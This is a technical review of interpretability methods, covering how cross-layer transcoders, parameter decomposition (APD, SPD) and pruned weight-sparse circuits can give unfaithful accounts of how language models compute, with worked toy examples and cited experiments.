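A lookup table usually needs more features than a calculation in steps, but the sparsity penalty does little to discourage it. The penalty applies only to features that are active on a given input, and a table can have many entries with only one or two active at a time.

Once a feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the penalty. Suppose it writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. The nine vectors concatenated have a length of √9 = 3, and the tanh shrinks the increase further. With c and the activation both equal to 1, the penalty rises from tanh(1) = 0.76 for one layer to tanh(3) = 0.995 for nine, an increase of less than a third. Nine separate features, one in each layer, would have a total penalty of 9 × 0.76, or about 6.9. Some CLTs use no penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Extra decoders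 don't count toward that number.

The same discount lets a CLT serve its purpose, which is to merge a chain of near-duplicates into one feature. That single feature is an accurate description if several layers each add to the same direction without reading one another's contributions, but a false one if a later layer reads what an earlier one computed and turns it into something else. The loss doesn't distinguish these cases when the reconstruction is equally good.

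### Signs of skipping in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect signs of unfaithfulness. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small under matched conditions. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features per token as later layers, while in the per-layer transcoders the number was similar across layers. They also built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. With a publicly available CLT, nearly all the positive contributions to the top prediction came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions built up steadily with depth.

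Both results fit the theory, but a faithful CLT would also lean somewhat towards early layers, because it assigns every merged chain to the layer where the chain begins. A preliminary result from Shabalin and Piotrowski is similarly ambiguous. In two public CLTs, the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron. Shortcuts would explain this, but so would features that several layers really compute together.

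Lange and colleagues showed what could go wrong in a case study of the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. With per-layer transcoders, they found two groups of features behind this prediction, one for forms of the word "sell" and one for lists of present-tense verbs. The second group also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing it made the model predict "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence that the researchers had made up. They found no counterpart to this group in the CLT, whose graph ran almost directly from the tokens to the answer, as if the model had memorised the text.

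The per-layer transcoders suggest that the model uses general grammar with a little memorisation, while the CLT suggests pure memorisation. The researchers concede that the CLT could be right and that the per-layer transcoders may have invented the intermediate step. Their steering results make this less likely, since the verb features have the expected effect on text that the model can't have memorised. But as the dispute over learned directions showed, steering along a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't use that direction.

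One reader of the study asked for inputs on which the CLT and the toy network give different outputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. This reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still be different methods. The lookup table above supports both sides, since it is plainly a different method, yet values between −1 and 1 wouldn't necessarily expose it. Another reader asked why a one-step circuit should count as unfaithful if a single layer can compute the function. The answer was that a CLT is supposed to show how this network computes it, and this network takes two steps. That seems right, and the difference matters in practice. Ablating e on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) changes the network's answer from true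 to false, but the CLT's graph predicts no change.

### Perturbing the original model

Anthropic's main safeguard is to test each graph on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues change the activation of a feature, or of a group of related features, and calculate how this would change the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. They fix those outputs at the new values, run the original model from there with its attention patterns frozen, and check whether later features and the final answer change as the graph predicts.

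In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete "36+59=". The graph showed separate paths for the last digit and for the rough size of the sum. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the rough size but added 9 to 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92.

The researchers also measured agreement more broadly on their 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. In a stricter test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies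 grew considerably over further layers, and larger CLTs did slightly worse than small ones. Per-layer transcoders had roughly similar cosine similarities. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their graphs may be accurate at a very coarse level but could be much improved.

Some of this agreement comes "for free", in the researchers' words. Suppose a graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C making a word more likely. Suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, because with attention frozen the link between them is a fixed product of A's decoder and B's encoder. Only the effects on C and on the word test a claim about the model. Direct links like the one from A to B probably account for part of the 0.72. In the case studies, the researchers also tended to change several features at once, often by more than switching them off, and to report the range of layers where the effect was largest.

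Such tests can even seem to confirm a graph that skips a step. In the XOR network's CLT, one feature recognises (1, −1, 1, −1) and writes to e, g and i. If a researcher switches it off in both layers, the patch itself sets i to 0. If they switch it off only in layer 0, e and g fall to 0, and the network's real second step then sets i to 0 as well. Either way, the answer changes as the graph predicts, although the graph is wrong about how the network computes it. To expose the shortcut, a researcher has to remove e, f, g and h before layer 1 reads them, while leaving a, b, c and d in place. Lange and colleagues did this, and the network stopped working. This is harder in a language model, because someone must first suspect that an intermediate step exists and find out where the model stores it.

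### Changes to training

Lange and colleagues proposed several changes to the way CLTs learn, none of which they had tested systematically. The most direct is to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately, so that writing to nine layers incurs nine times the penalty of writing to one. A reader who had tried something similar on a Qwen 3 model reported little difference in how active features were distributed over the layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next five or so layers. This would greatly reduce the compute needed for training and prevent the longest jumps, but it would not prevent the XOR shortcut, which spans only two layers. They also suggested rewarding features whose activations track those of actual neurons.

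Shabalin and Piotrowski tried a related idea on per-layer transcoders. They initialized the encoder vectors to the directions of the MLP's own neurons instead of to random numbers. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the share of features whose encoder ended up reasonably close to a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner. They do not claim that the resulting transcoders are faithful.

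The newest training method, from Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues' *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), has a different goal. It fixes the total number of active features per token in a CLT and keeps the highest-ranked features across all layers, so the number in each layer can vary. On Qwen3-8B-Base, with 360 active features over 36 layers, this left 27.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.6% when every layer had to use exactly 10 features. The average replacement score rose from 0.577 to 0.617. But layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, received 13.8 features per token on average, nearly as many as the hardest layers, while the last layer received 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues connect this with Lange and colleagues' point that a feature can write to more layers without adding to the count of active features. Their method may strengthen the incentive to use such features, because it ranks features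 by activation multiplied by the combined length of all their decoder vectors, so a feature that writes to more layers is more likely to be kept. The higher replacement score doesn't show that the graphs are more faithful, since a shortcut that predicts later layers well would also raise it.

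## Requiring the pieces to sum to the model's weights, from 2025

A transcoder has its own weights, so it may compute an answer differently from the model. In January 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits the model's own weights instead of training a replacement. The pieces, called parameter components, must sum to the original weights. This rules out many false explanations, but not all, because a lookup table can also be written as pieces that sum exactly to the model's weights.

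### Three aims and three losses

All of a network's weights form one long list of numbers, θ*. A parameter component P_c is another list of the same length, so it can include weights from any neuron, head or layer. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may lie in several layers, but together they form one direction in the space of all possible weights. Changing the network along that direction should change the output on inputs that call for the fact, while deleting the direction should make no difference on other inputs.

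Braun and colleagues want components with three properties:

- Faithfulness: the components sum to θ*.
- Minimality: on any one input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little machinery as possible. The measure is the rank of its matrices. A matrix of rank one reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such matrices.

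Minimality and simplicity both come from the idea that the best decomposition gives the shortest description of what the network does on each input. Naming an active component out of C takes log₂C bits, and each of its ranks adds another α bits. Two rank-one pieces that are always active together therefore take 2 log₂C + 2α bits as separate components but only log₂C + 2α as one component of rank two, so merging them shortens the description.

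Ranks and counts don't have gradients, so APD trains on an approximation:

L = L_faithfulness + β L_minimality + α L_simplicity

L_faithfulness = ‖θ* − Σ_c P_c‖²

L_minimality = D(f(x | θ*), f(x | Σ_c s_c P_c))

L_simplicity = Σ_c s_c Σ_m |λ_{c,m}|^p

Here f(x | θ) is the output of a network with weights θ on input x, and D measures the difference between two outputs. The switch s_c is 1 if component c is active on x and 0 if not. The λ_{c,m} are the singular values of component c's matrices, and each one gives the strength of a rank-one part. With p between 0 and 1, the penalty pushes the small singular values to zero.

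To set the switches, APD uses gradients to estimate how much the output depends on each component, and keeps the k components with the highest scores. In practice k is an average over a batch, so some inputs can use more components than others. APD then runs the network with only those components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

In some experiments the components also had to reproduce some of the network's hidden activations, because they might otherwise learn to produce the right output by a different computation. Braun and colleagues didn't want to match all the activations, because unused components probably add a little noise to them that the next nonlinearity filters out, and an explanation shouldn't have to reproduce that noise. They call the right balance an open problem.

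### APD on toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they could work out what the components should be. One takes five inputs, few of which are nonzero at a time, squeezes them into two numbers and recovers them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W multiplies one input. If only that input is nonzero, deleting the other columns hardly changes the output, so the five columns are the natural mechanisms. APD found five components that pointed in almost the same directions as the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, couldn't have found all five, because it splits a matrix with two rows into at most two parts.

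Another network computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so each neuron has to help compute several functions. APD learned a component for each function. To test whether the components for unused inputs were really inactive, the researchers repeatedly deleted half of the components at random, but spared those for the inputs in use. The output usually changed little, but the error was much larger for some inputs because certain components also computed part of a second function. When the researchers spread the neurons over two layers, APD still found a component for each function, but more of the components also computed part of another.

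These results took a lot of tuning because small changes in the settings could ruin a run. The researchers describe the run they show for a hand-built network as cherry-picked. Memory was also a problem, since every component could be as large as the whole network.

### What the sum guarantees

If the pieces sum exactly to the model's weights, together they reproduce its behaviour on every possible input, which comparing outputs could not establish. In practice, training produces only an approximate sum, but researchers can measure the error directly in the weights, without test data.

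In their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues point out another advantage. Every combination of the pieces, even one in which some pieces are only partly present, is a possible setting of the original network's weights. A transcoder, by contrast, may compute functions that the layer it replaces couldn't compute with any weights. Combining pieces of the weights can't add neurons, so no combination could hold all eight features of the XOR network's lookup table at once in layer 0, which has only four neurons.

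But a decomposition may use a different combination of components for each input, so it could still be another kind of lookup table. Braun and colleagues seem to have underestimated this when they argued that requiring the components to sum to the model's weights prevents the feature splitting seen in larger SAEs. In their example, a transcoder could keep adding finer features for a layer that only multiplies by a matrix. They argue that adding parameter components would make the sum differ from the weights, but this is true only if no other component offsets the additions.

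### A lookup table with the right sum

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by the 2×2 identity matrix W = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], so it returns the input unchanged. The data contain two inputs, x1 = (1, 0) and x2 = (1, 1). The natural way to split W is along the diagonal, into [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which copies the first number, and [[0, 0], [0, 1]], which copies the second. Then x1 needs only the first piece, and x2 needs both.

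The following split needs only one piece for each input:

A = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], for x1

B = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]], for x2

R = W − A − B = [[−0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]], the leftover

A correctly turns x1 into (1, 0), B correctly turns x2 into (1, 1), and the leftover, R, makes the pieces sum exactly to the layer's weights. A and B are also as simple as the diagonal pieces, since each has rank one, with a single nonzero singular value of 1. R has rank two, but the simplicity loss doesn't count it because it is never active. Yet B averages the two numbers and writes the average twice, which the layer doesn't do.

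If k were 1, APD's losses would favour this split over the natural one. APD's gradient scores would select A on x1 and B on x2, and the output would be right on both inputs. The natural split would get x2 wrong, because x2 needs both pieces and only one could be active.

The trick also works for any matrix W and any finite list of nonzero inputs. For each input x, the rank-one piece W x xᵀ / ‖x‖² maps x to Wx. This piece is A for x1 and B for x2. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same trick for a whole network. Each training example gets its own made-up component, which gives the model's output on that example, and one last component supplies whatever is missing from the sum. Someone could build this decomposition without looking inside the model. It would reproduce the model's output on every training example perfectly, but it would fail on new inputs, and we would learn nothing from it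 about how the model works.

The fault shows up in what the supposedly inactive pieces do:

| Input | From A | From B | From R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| x2 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) |

On x1, B and R both contribute to the output, but their contributions cancel. Shrinking both by the same factor doesn't change the output, but keeping B and removing R gives (1.5, 0.5). On x2, keeping A and removing R gives (2, 1). The natural split avoids this problem. On x1, the piece that copies the second number contributes (0, 0), so removing any fraction of it doesn't change the output. On x2, both pieces are important, so there is nothing to remove.

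### Every path from the whole to the part

Braun and colleagues saw this problem and described a version of it in an appendix. Their example uses a set of expert networks, each good at one of the model's tasks but unrelated to its mechanisms, plus a final component that corrects the sum. To exclude such cases, they proposed a stricter definition of "inactive". Let γ_c(x, t) be the fraction of component c that remains at stage t of an ablation, with t going from 0 to 1:

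γ_c(x, 0) = 1 and γ_c(x, 1) = s_c(x)

κ(x, t) = Σ_c γ_c(x, t) P_c

f(x | κ(x, t)) ≈ f(x | θ*)

The ablation starts from the full model and shrinks the inactive components until only the active ones remain. The output has to stay approximately the same along every monotone path, meaning any path on which no component grows back.

The straight path shrinks all the inactive components at the same rate. In the example, it leaves the output for x1 at (1, 0) throughout, because B and R keep cancelling, so the false split passes. A path that removes R first and B afterwards has the same start and end, but the output is (1.5, 0.5) in between. (Integrated gradients also follows a path, but through the inputs.)

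A monotone path can pass through any mixture that keeps the active components whole and includes each inactive one to some degree between 0 and 1, so the condition covers every such mixture. With 20 inactive components, there are over a million combinations of which to keep and which to delete, before counting partial deletions.

APD doesn't check these mixtures during training and relies on its gradient scores instead. In the example, A scores 0.71 on x1, but B and R each score 0.50, so neither is close to inert. APD misses this because it uses only the ranking, in which A comes first.

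Braun and colleagues use the name linear parameter decomposition for any method that looks for components satisfying both the sum and the path condition. Such a method can recover a network's mechanisms only if they add up to the network and removing the unused ones doesn't disturb the rest. This assumption, which they call parameter linearity, held approximately in their toy networks. It also holds, apart from a little noise, in theoretical constructions that pack more circuits into a network than it has neurons. Whether it holds in large trained networks is an empirical question.

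### Random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, found a way to check the mixtures directly, a few at a time. Their method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), appeared in June 2025. It replaces APD's large components with rank-one subcomponents, each confined to a single weight matrix:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Subcomponent c reads from the direction V_c and writes to the direction U_c. Storing only these two vectors saves a great deal of memory. An MLP matrix in GPT-2 small has 768 × 3,072 entries, or about 2.4 million, but each of its subcomponents needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so SPD can separate mechanisms that overlap. If a mechanism has a higher rank or spans several layers, researchers have to assemble it afterwards from subcomponents that are active together.

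SPD also drops the fixed number k. Each subcomponent instead has a causal importance g_c(x), a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how far it must be kept on input x. Measuring this exactly would take too many runs, so a very small network for each subcomponent learns to predict it from how strongly the incoming activations align with V_c. In each training step, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a random mask:

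m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently for each subcomponent. If g_c is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays whole. If g_c is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. A value of 0.95 allows SPD to remove up to 5%.

The training loss has four terms:

- the squared difference between the subcomponents' sum and the real weights
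- the difference between the model's output and the output with random masks everywhere
- the same difference with masks in only one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal
- a penalty on importance, Σ_c g_c^p, without which the method could declare everything important

*Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, an account of the method from the researchers' current company, Goodfire, compares this to Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without making it fall.

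Every set of masks that SPD draws is a point on some monotone path. Over many draws, the loss approximates the average error over all permitted mixtures, and the researchers found that one draw per training step was enough. In the 2×2 example, suppose A alone is important on x1 and B alone on x2. The masked output for x1 is then

(1, 0) + ½ (r_B − r_R) × (1, 1)

The squared difference between two independent random numbers of this kind averages 1/6, so the squared error averages 1/12. On x2, the squared error averages 1/6. SPD would have to divide R into two rank-one pieces, but dividing it by rows would give the same averages. The natural split has no error on either input. The false split could avoid error only if every piece were marked important on both inputs, and then it would no longer be sparse.

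The result still depends on the strength of the importance penalty, β. Over the two inputs, the natural split has three important pieces and no error, so its loss is 3β. The false split has two important pieces and a total error of 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, so its loss is 2β + 1/4. If β is greater than 1/4, the false split has the lower loss despite the random masks. A low average can also hide rare combinations that do great damage, so a 2026 method looks for the worst masks instead of drawing them at random.

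### SPD on toy networks

In the network that compresses five inputs into two numbers, SPD's pieces matched the columns of W almost perfectly, and their average length was within 1% of the correct value. APD's pieces were too short because its simplicity loss penalises the size of the weights. SPD penalises only the importances, so its penalty doesn't push the weights to shrink.

To test for feature splitting, the SPD team inserted an identity matrix between the step that compresses the inputs and the step that recovers them. The five inputs pass through this 2×2 matrix in five different directions, so a decomposition could act as a lookup table, with a separate piece for each input. SPD could use up to 20 pieces but used two, which sum to the matrix and are active on almost every input. It also found the right number of pieces, ten, in a larger network with a 10×10 identity matrix. APD couldn't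 find the right pieces in these networks.

APD and SPD gave conflicting answers for the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both divided the matrix that feeds the neurons into one piece per function. APD also divided the neurons' output matrix into roughly one piece per function, but SPD divided it into 50 pieces that nearly all became active whatever the input, so they form a single block of rank 50.

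Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that APD decomposed this matrix incorrectly, probably because k was badly chosen. They hadn't known in advance which answer to expect, so this conclusion depends on how well the two decompositions fit. SPD's fits better, since its pieces don't carry out parts of secondary functions and they match the neurons' real contributions more closely. When the researchers made the importance penalty too strong, SPD also split the matrix into about one piece per function, and its output errors rose. The 2×2 example shows the same effect when β is above 1/4.

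SPD also handled a network with 102 functions and 51 neurons spread over three layers, while APD had struggled with more than two layers. But the results for networks with several layers depended partly on the random seed. The researchers note that both methods still favour mechanisms that fit within a single layer.

### Small transformers

Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to text in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. In the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" matters more than the first for predicting what comes next, but an importance predictor that uses only one token's activation might have to give both the same importance. They therefore added a small attention step so that a piece's importance at one position can depend on the other tokens.

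One test of SPD used a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, trained on an induction task. A special token appears twice in each sequence, the second time at the end, and the network has to output whatever followed it the first time. SPD found a single subcomponent in each query and key matrix and in the first layer's value matrix. It found 11 in the second layer's value matrix, which makes sense because that matrix has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. The subcomponents were active mostly at the positions that the standard account of induction predicts.

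The masked network's output was almost identical to the original's, with a KL divergence of about 0.0001. Its attention patterns differed from the original's by only 0.002 in the second layer but by 0.385 in the first. The first-layer difference may be harmless, because the loss counted only the last token, and most positions in the first layer don't affect that token. But it means the decomposition describes only the steps that matter for this output, not everything the first layer does.

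Christensen and Smith then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using only the sentences "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". This showed that, with so little data, the decomposition could "cheat", as they put it, by writing a new mechanism into parts of the network that these sentences don't use. A few pieces in the last layer could produce "golf", and the importances everywhere else could drop to zero. Requiring the pieces to sum to the weights doesn't prevent this, since other pieces can cancel the new mechanism in the full sum, as R does in the 2×2 example.

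The remedy was to replace only a random selection of layers in each training step and keep the original weights in the others. A made-up mechanism in the last layer then won't always be in use, and when it is, it may interfere with what the original layers normally compute. This makes such a mechanism harder to learn but doesn't rule it out.

With this change, 96 subcomponents were active on the two sentences. Two in the first MLP responded only to parts of Bryant's name, and one responded only to "Woods". Removing either athlete's directions from the original model made his sport a much less likely answer but had little effect on the other sentence. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. The researchers suggest that the network may store these facts in the first MLP, though, as with ROME, a successful edit doesn't prove where they are stored.

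### Too few inputs

Even a decomposition that passes every ablation test on its own data can be wrong about other inputs. Suppose the 2×2 identity layer only ever receives x1 = (1, 0), and someone splits it into these two pieces:

P = [[1, 7], [0, 0]]

Q = [[0, −7], [0, 1]]

P and Q each have rank one, and they sum to the identity. On x1, P gives the right answer and Q gives (0, 0), so removing any fraction of Q doesn't change the output. The split therefore satisfies both the sum condition and the path condition. But the 7 is arbitrary, because the second entry of x1 is zero and the second column doesn't affect the output. On x2 = (1, 1), P alone gives (8, 0) instead of (1, 1).

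In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) found the same problem in a 12-layer language model. They decomposed it using only the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers normally follow with "np" and "pd". The pieces reproduced the model's answers to both prompts, but ablating any of them badly damaged the model's performance on ordinary text.

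Their solution deliberately keeps a leftover for every weight matrix, a catch-all component equal to the real matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents. On the two prompts, the model has to give the right answer even when training removes some or all of the catch-all, so the subcomponents must be able to produce that answer without relying on it. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays fully on, and training penalises any subcomponent that is still needed. This pushes the subcomponents to interfere as little as possible with everything else the model does. In the 2×2 example, a few ordinary inputs such as x2 would expose the 7, because P and Q would both have to count as important to give (1, 1).

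With the catch-all and the ordinary text, the researchers found 248 subcomponents, about five per matrix. Some, such as those that respond at the start of every line, were also active on ordinary text. Others were specific to one of the two completions. Deleting these erased the completion but barely changed the model's predictions on other text (KL divergence below 0.01).

Redundant mechanisms can make a decomposition incomplete, as they can a circuit. The decomposition can mark one mechanism as important and the other as unimportant. Every permitted ablation then leaves the answer intact, and the importance penalty is lower than if both were marked important. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that a decomposition could lose real mechanisms this way. They think the risk may be greater with a catch-all, which absorbs whatever the subcomponents leave out.

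## Pruned circuits that do things the model does not, 2025 to 2026

Parameter decomposition tries to separate the mechanisms of an ordinary trained network. Another option is to train a network whose mechanisms are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a person can trace. But to find the circuit for a particular task, researchers still have to prune the network, removing every part that the task doesn't seem to need. The resulting circuit can work differently from the full network.

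### Training with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues trained the models to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a dense network, an ordinary one with few or no zeros, and reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability.

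The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, their pruning method learns which nodes to keep. These nodes are much smaller than attention heads. A node can be one neuron, one channel inside a head, or one place where a layer reads or writes a single number in the residual stream. Pruning fixes every other node at its average activation over the training data, and gradient descent adjusts the selection to minimise

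task loss + k × (number of nodes kept)

The task loss is the cross-entropy on the right answer, and k sets the penalty for each node. The researchers usually looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of 86%.

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In it, one early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

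### OpenAI's own checks

The best evidence for these circuits is a successful prediction about the unpruned model. One circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding tokens. If the unpruned model does this too, a long list should dilute the average and cause errors. The unpruned model did close nested lists wrongly when they were long, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a code comment also made the model treat a flat list as nested.

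Gao and colleagues also ablated the circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact, and performance on the task dropped sharply. But they acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, they found it much harder to get good scores when they replaced the omitted nodes' activations with resampled values instead of averages. They defend averages by arguing that pushing activations to unusual values should hurt performance much more often than it helps. This may be true of an arbitrary ablation, but pruning searches a huge number of possible ablations for the ones that help.

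### Masks on random networks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) had already shown how much such a search can achieve. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, they learned only which weights of an untrained network to keep, and left those weights at their random starting values. One network masked this way recognised 95.3% of handwritten digits, compared with 97.7% after normal training. Another classified 65.4% of small colour photos correctly, compared with 75.4% after normal training. They concluded that masking is itself a kind of training.

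*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) extended this to ImageNet. Using 30% of the weights in a large random network, the researchers reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a smaller trained network. They argue that a large random network should contain a good subnetwork because it has so many possible ones. If each of S subnetworks has a tiny probability q of being good enough, the probability that none is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows.

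The effect also occurs with text. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) found masks that made a transformer with random weights translate between languages. With pretrained word embeddings, the masked transformer reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark.

A random network contains no method for translating, so the method must come from the choice of mask. Conmy and colleagues cited Ramanujan's result as a reason to test circuit searches on reset networks.

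The masks for image networks keep millions of weights, whereas OpenAI's circuits may have only a dozen nodes. But even a small selection leaves a lot of freedom, since there are more than 10^87 ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000.

### Nodes that cancel

In a trained network, pruning can change the answer by removing nodes that normally cancel others. Suppose node A adds 2 to the logit of some answer and node B subtracts 2, so that together they leave the model neither for nor against it. A circuit that keeps only A favours the answer by 2 logits, or odds of about 7 to 1. Keeping half of B as well reduces the margin to 1 logit. If B were unimportant, the amount kept wouldn't matter, so the partial ablation shows that the circuit's answer depends on removing B.

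Comparing the circuit's output with the model's would also reveal this error, but the OpenAI pruning method compares the circuit's output only with the right answer. Comparing outputs isn't always enough. Suppose a third node, C, also adds 2. The full model now favours the answer by 2, and so does A alone. Removing A from the model lowers the total to 0, so A also passes the ablation test. Shrinking B and C together changes nothing, because they cancel, but keeping A and half of B without C lowers the total to 1. The random masks in stochastic parameter decomposition would reveal this, since they vary each omitted part independently.

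### A circuit for a nonsense task

In the LessWrong forum post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the OpenAI study with two-layer transformers trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of the three tasks, and two of them did on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then compared the circuits with the models they came from.

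One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she", which took about 10 nodes. Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, so the correct next word after "when rita went to the woods," was "when". English has no such rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy.

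This circuit has to use the gender of the name, which the model does represent, but the link from gender to "is" and "when" comes from the pruning. Sutter and colleagues had imposed a similar made-up rule on a language model by learning a mapping, whereas here deleting nodes was enough. Drori found it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes than the real one, but still thought 30 was very few.

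A reader of the post objected that a screw's shape still reveals its purpose, even though someone who searches enough random pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw. This is a fair reply to the results on random networks, which show only that a search can produce a spurious circuit. Drori's other experiments are stronger evidence because they check what the same nodes do before and after pruning.

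### Nodes that change roles

The pronoun circuit moves information through one attention head. In the original model, that head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the circuit, it attends equally to every token, because pruning removed all the nodes that form its queries and keys. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes are strongly active on names and barely active on anything else. Someone who studied only the circuit would conclude that the head doesn't need to attend selectively to the name, and would miss that it does so in the original model.

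Some nodes also respond to different things once their inputs are gone. Drori gives three examples:

- A node that is positive on male names in the original model is negative on female names in the circuit.
- In a circuit for a two-name task, a node tracks the gender of the first name and uses it to lower the score of "him". In the original model, the node's activation at the last token doesn't depend on the first name.
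- A node separates questions from statements in the circuit but not in the original model.

The first change could happen if one input to the node is −1 on female names, another is +1 on all names, and pruning removes the second. Before pruning, the node gives 0 for female names and +1 for male ones. Afterwards, it gives −1 for female names and 0 for male ones. It still distinguishes the genders, but the other two nodes now have roles in the circuit that they don't have in the model. A label based on a node's activations in the pruned circuit can therefore misdescribe the model, even if it fits the circuit perfectly.

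### The wrong rule on new prompts

The two-name task uses sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also get the right answer by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Prompts with two names of the same gender distinguish these rules.

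The original model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they were the same. Drori pruned it 100 times, changing only the random starting mask and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits assigned almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts, as they would if they followed only the second rule.

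All 77 circuits came from one model, so the search produced the differences between them. The model may partly rely on the second name, which would fit its lower accuracy on same-gender prompts. But a circuit that relies only on the second name can't fully explain a model that gets most of those prompts right. Testing the circuit on the original type of prompt wouldn't reveal this problem, just as testing Li and colleagues' transformers on familiar bracket strings didn't reveal which rule they had learned.

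### The layer-norm loophole

Before they compute the output, transformers apply layer normalisation (layer norm), which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing nodes usually makes the stream smaller, so layer norm amplifies whatever remains.

Suppose ten nodes each add 0.5 in the direction that favours the right answer, and the stream has length 10. After rescaling, their combined effect is 5/10 = 0.5. If a circuit keeps only one of these nodes and the stream shrinks to length 1, that node's effect is 0.5/1 = 0.5, the same as the combined effect of all ten.

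To prevent this amplification, Drori recorded the scaling factors from the original model and used them in the pruned one. In the example, the remaining node's effect would be 0.5/10 = 0.05. With this change, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, which suggests the small ones had relied on the amplification.

On same-gender prompts, freezing the factors made circuits from a larger model generalise better but those from a smaller model generalise worse. Drori had chosen the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them in all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice could explain some of the difference. Drori still thinks freezing is right in principle, but it doesn't fix the pruning method on its own.

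Another step in the OpenAI method can make a weak signal look strong. Pruned models are often badly calibrated, so after pruning, the method fits a scale and a shift to the circuit's final logits. Gao and colleagues write that they aren't sure this step is justified in general.

### Is sparse training at fault?

Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising. One important difference from OpenAI's experiments is that Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values, because this usually gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thought averages might have produced more faithful circuits, though the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. A commenter who appears to have worked on the OpenAI study had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. The replication therefore shows that this kind of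 pruning can produce very unfaithful circuits, but it doesn't show how often OpenAI's published circuits have the same faults.

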